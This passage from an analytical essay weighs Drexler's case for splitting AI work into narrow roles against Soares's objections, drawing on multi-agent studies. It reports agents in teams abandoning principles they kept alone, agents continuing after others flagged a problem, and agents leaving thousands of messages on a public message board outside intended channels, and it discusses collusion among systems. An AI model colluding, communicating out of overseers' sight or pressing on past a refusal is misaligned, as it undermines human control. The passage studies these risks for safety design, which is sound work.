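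He also disputes the third premise. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues that intelligence and goals are separate properties, and that current systems apply their abilities when someone gives them a task or role. Training selected them for doing tasks well, whereas evolution selected animals for survival.

If a model does go wrong, Drexler relies on the rest of the organisation. In his role architectures, little depends on any one proposal or evaluation, so the work can tolerate some faulty components. The human guidance he describes includes choosing among the plans, so a capable service could propose something dangerous without being able to carry it out.

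This protection would fail if the services conspired. Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that conspiracy becomes harder as systems differ more in knowledge, situation and role, especially if some of them are auditors or attackers. Critics answer that systems much cleverer than their designers would see that they could all gain by cooperating, and would find unforeseen ways to do it. Drexler considers this too vague to justify abandoning a promising approach. The disagreement is hard to settle by experiment because it concerns systems more capable than any available for testing.

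### Which parts of the dispute current evidence touches

Today's teams don't fit neatly into either half of Soares's dilemma. The roles are narrow, but a general model usually fills each one. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, the web-search intern ran on the same model as the research director. So the parts of a team aren't necessarily weak, and Soares is right that giving a model a narrow role doesn't remove any faults it has. These experiments don't show whether such a team could do work on the scale he describes.

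On the third premise, the AI Organizations study gives limited support to a milder claim, that good behaviour may not fully carry over to a new setting. Opus 4.1 followed its principles when working alone but often failed to do so in a team, which is a reason to test models in the teams where they will work. The study isn't evidence of a sharp left turn, though, because the failures happened without any sudden gain in ability and the gap was much smaller in the next model.

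The study also shows one way fault tolerance can fail, because some of the consultancy's agents saw the problem but the others could carry on without them. Drexler's design has two safeguards that the consultancy lacked, rival plans and a person who chooses among them. The results are therefore evidence against dividing work without these safeguards, but they don't test his full proposal.

Agents may also communicate in ways that their developers didn't intend. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the board to communicate during a web-retrieval task. The posts don't show that the agents were conspiring against anyone, but a developer who relies on keeping agents apart has to control every website and file where they could leave messages, as well as the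 messages the harness passes between them.

The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that teams did slightly worse than single agents on average, which would give developers a reason to prefer undivided systems. But Shen and colleagues' Opus 4.1 teams were better at meeting clients' goals, so developers might prefer teams even when they are less safe. Neither study provides much evidence about how fast far more capable systems would improve.

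A more modest case for dividing the work doesn't depend on Drexler being right. Cosmos Institute's *of swarms and sand gods* compares relying on one model's good character to a population trusting a single king, and recommends many separate instances with strict rules for communication. It accepts that the models still need to be aligned. Under this view, division limits the damage from faults that training has missed. Soares's objection then applies only to people who expect division to replace that training.

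For harm, the fifth premise can fail even when each agent would behave well alone. The effect ranges from almost nothing to several points on a seven-point scale, depending on the model and the task, so a developer can't infer a team's safety from tests of its members. In the supplier example, the company should have at least one agent read the whole request and judge its purpose. If any agent refuses, the harness should hold the job until someone other than the requester has looked at it. Nobody has yet tested whether this would make the team as safe as its members, but it would at least prevent the other agents from simply continuing after one has refused.
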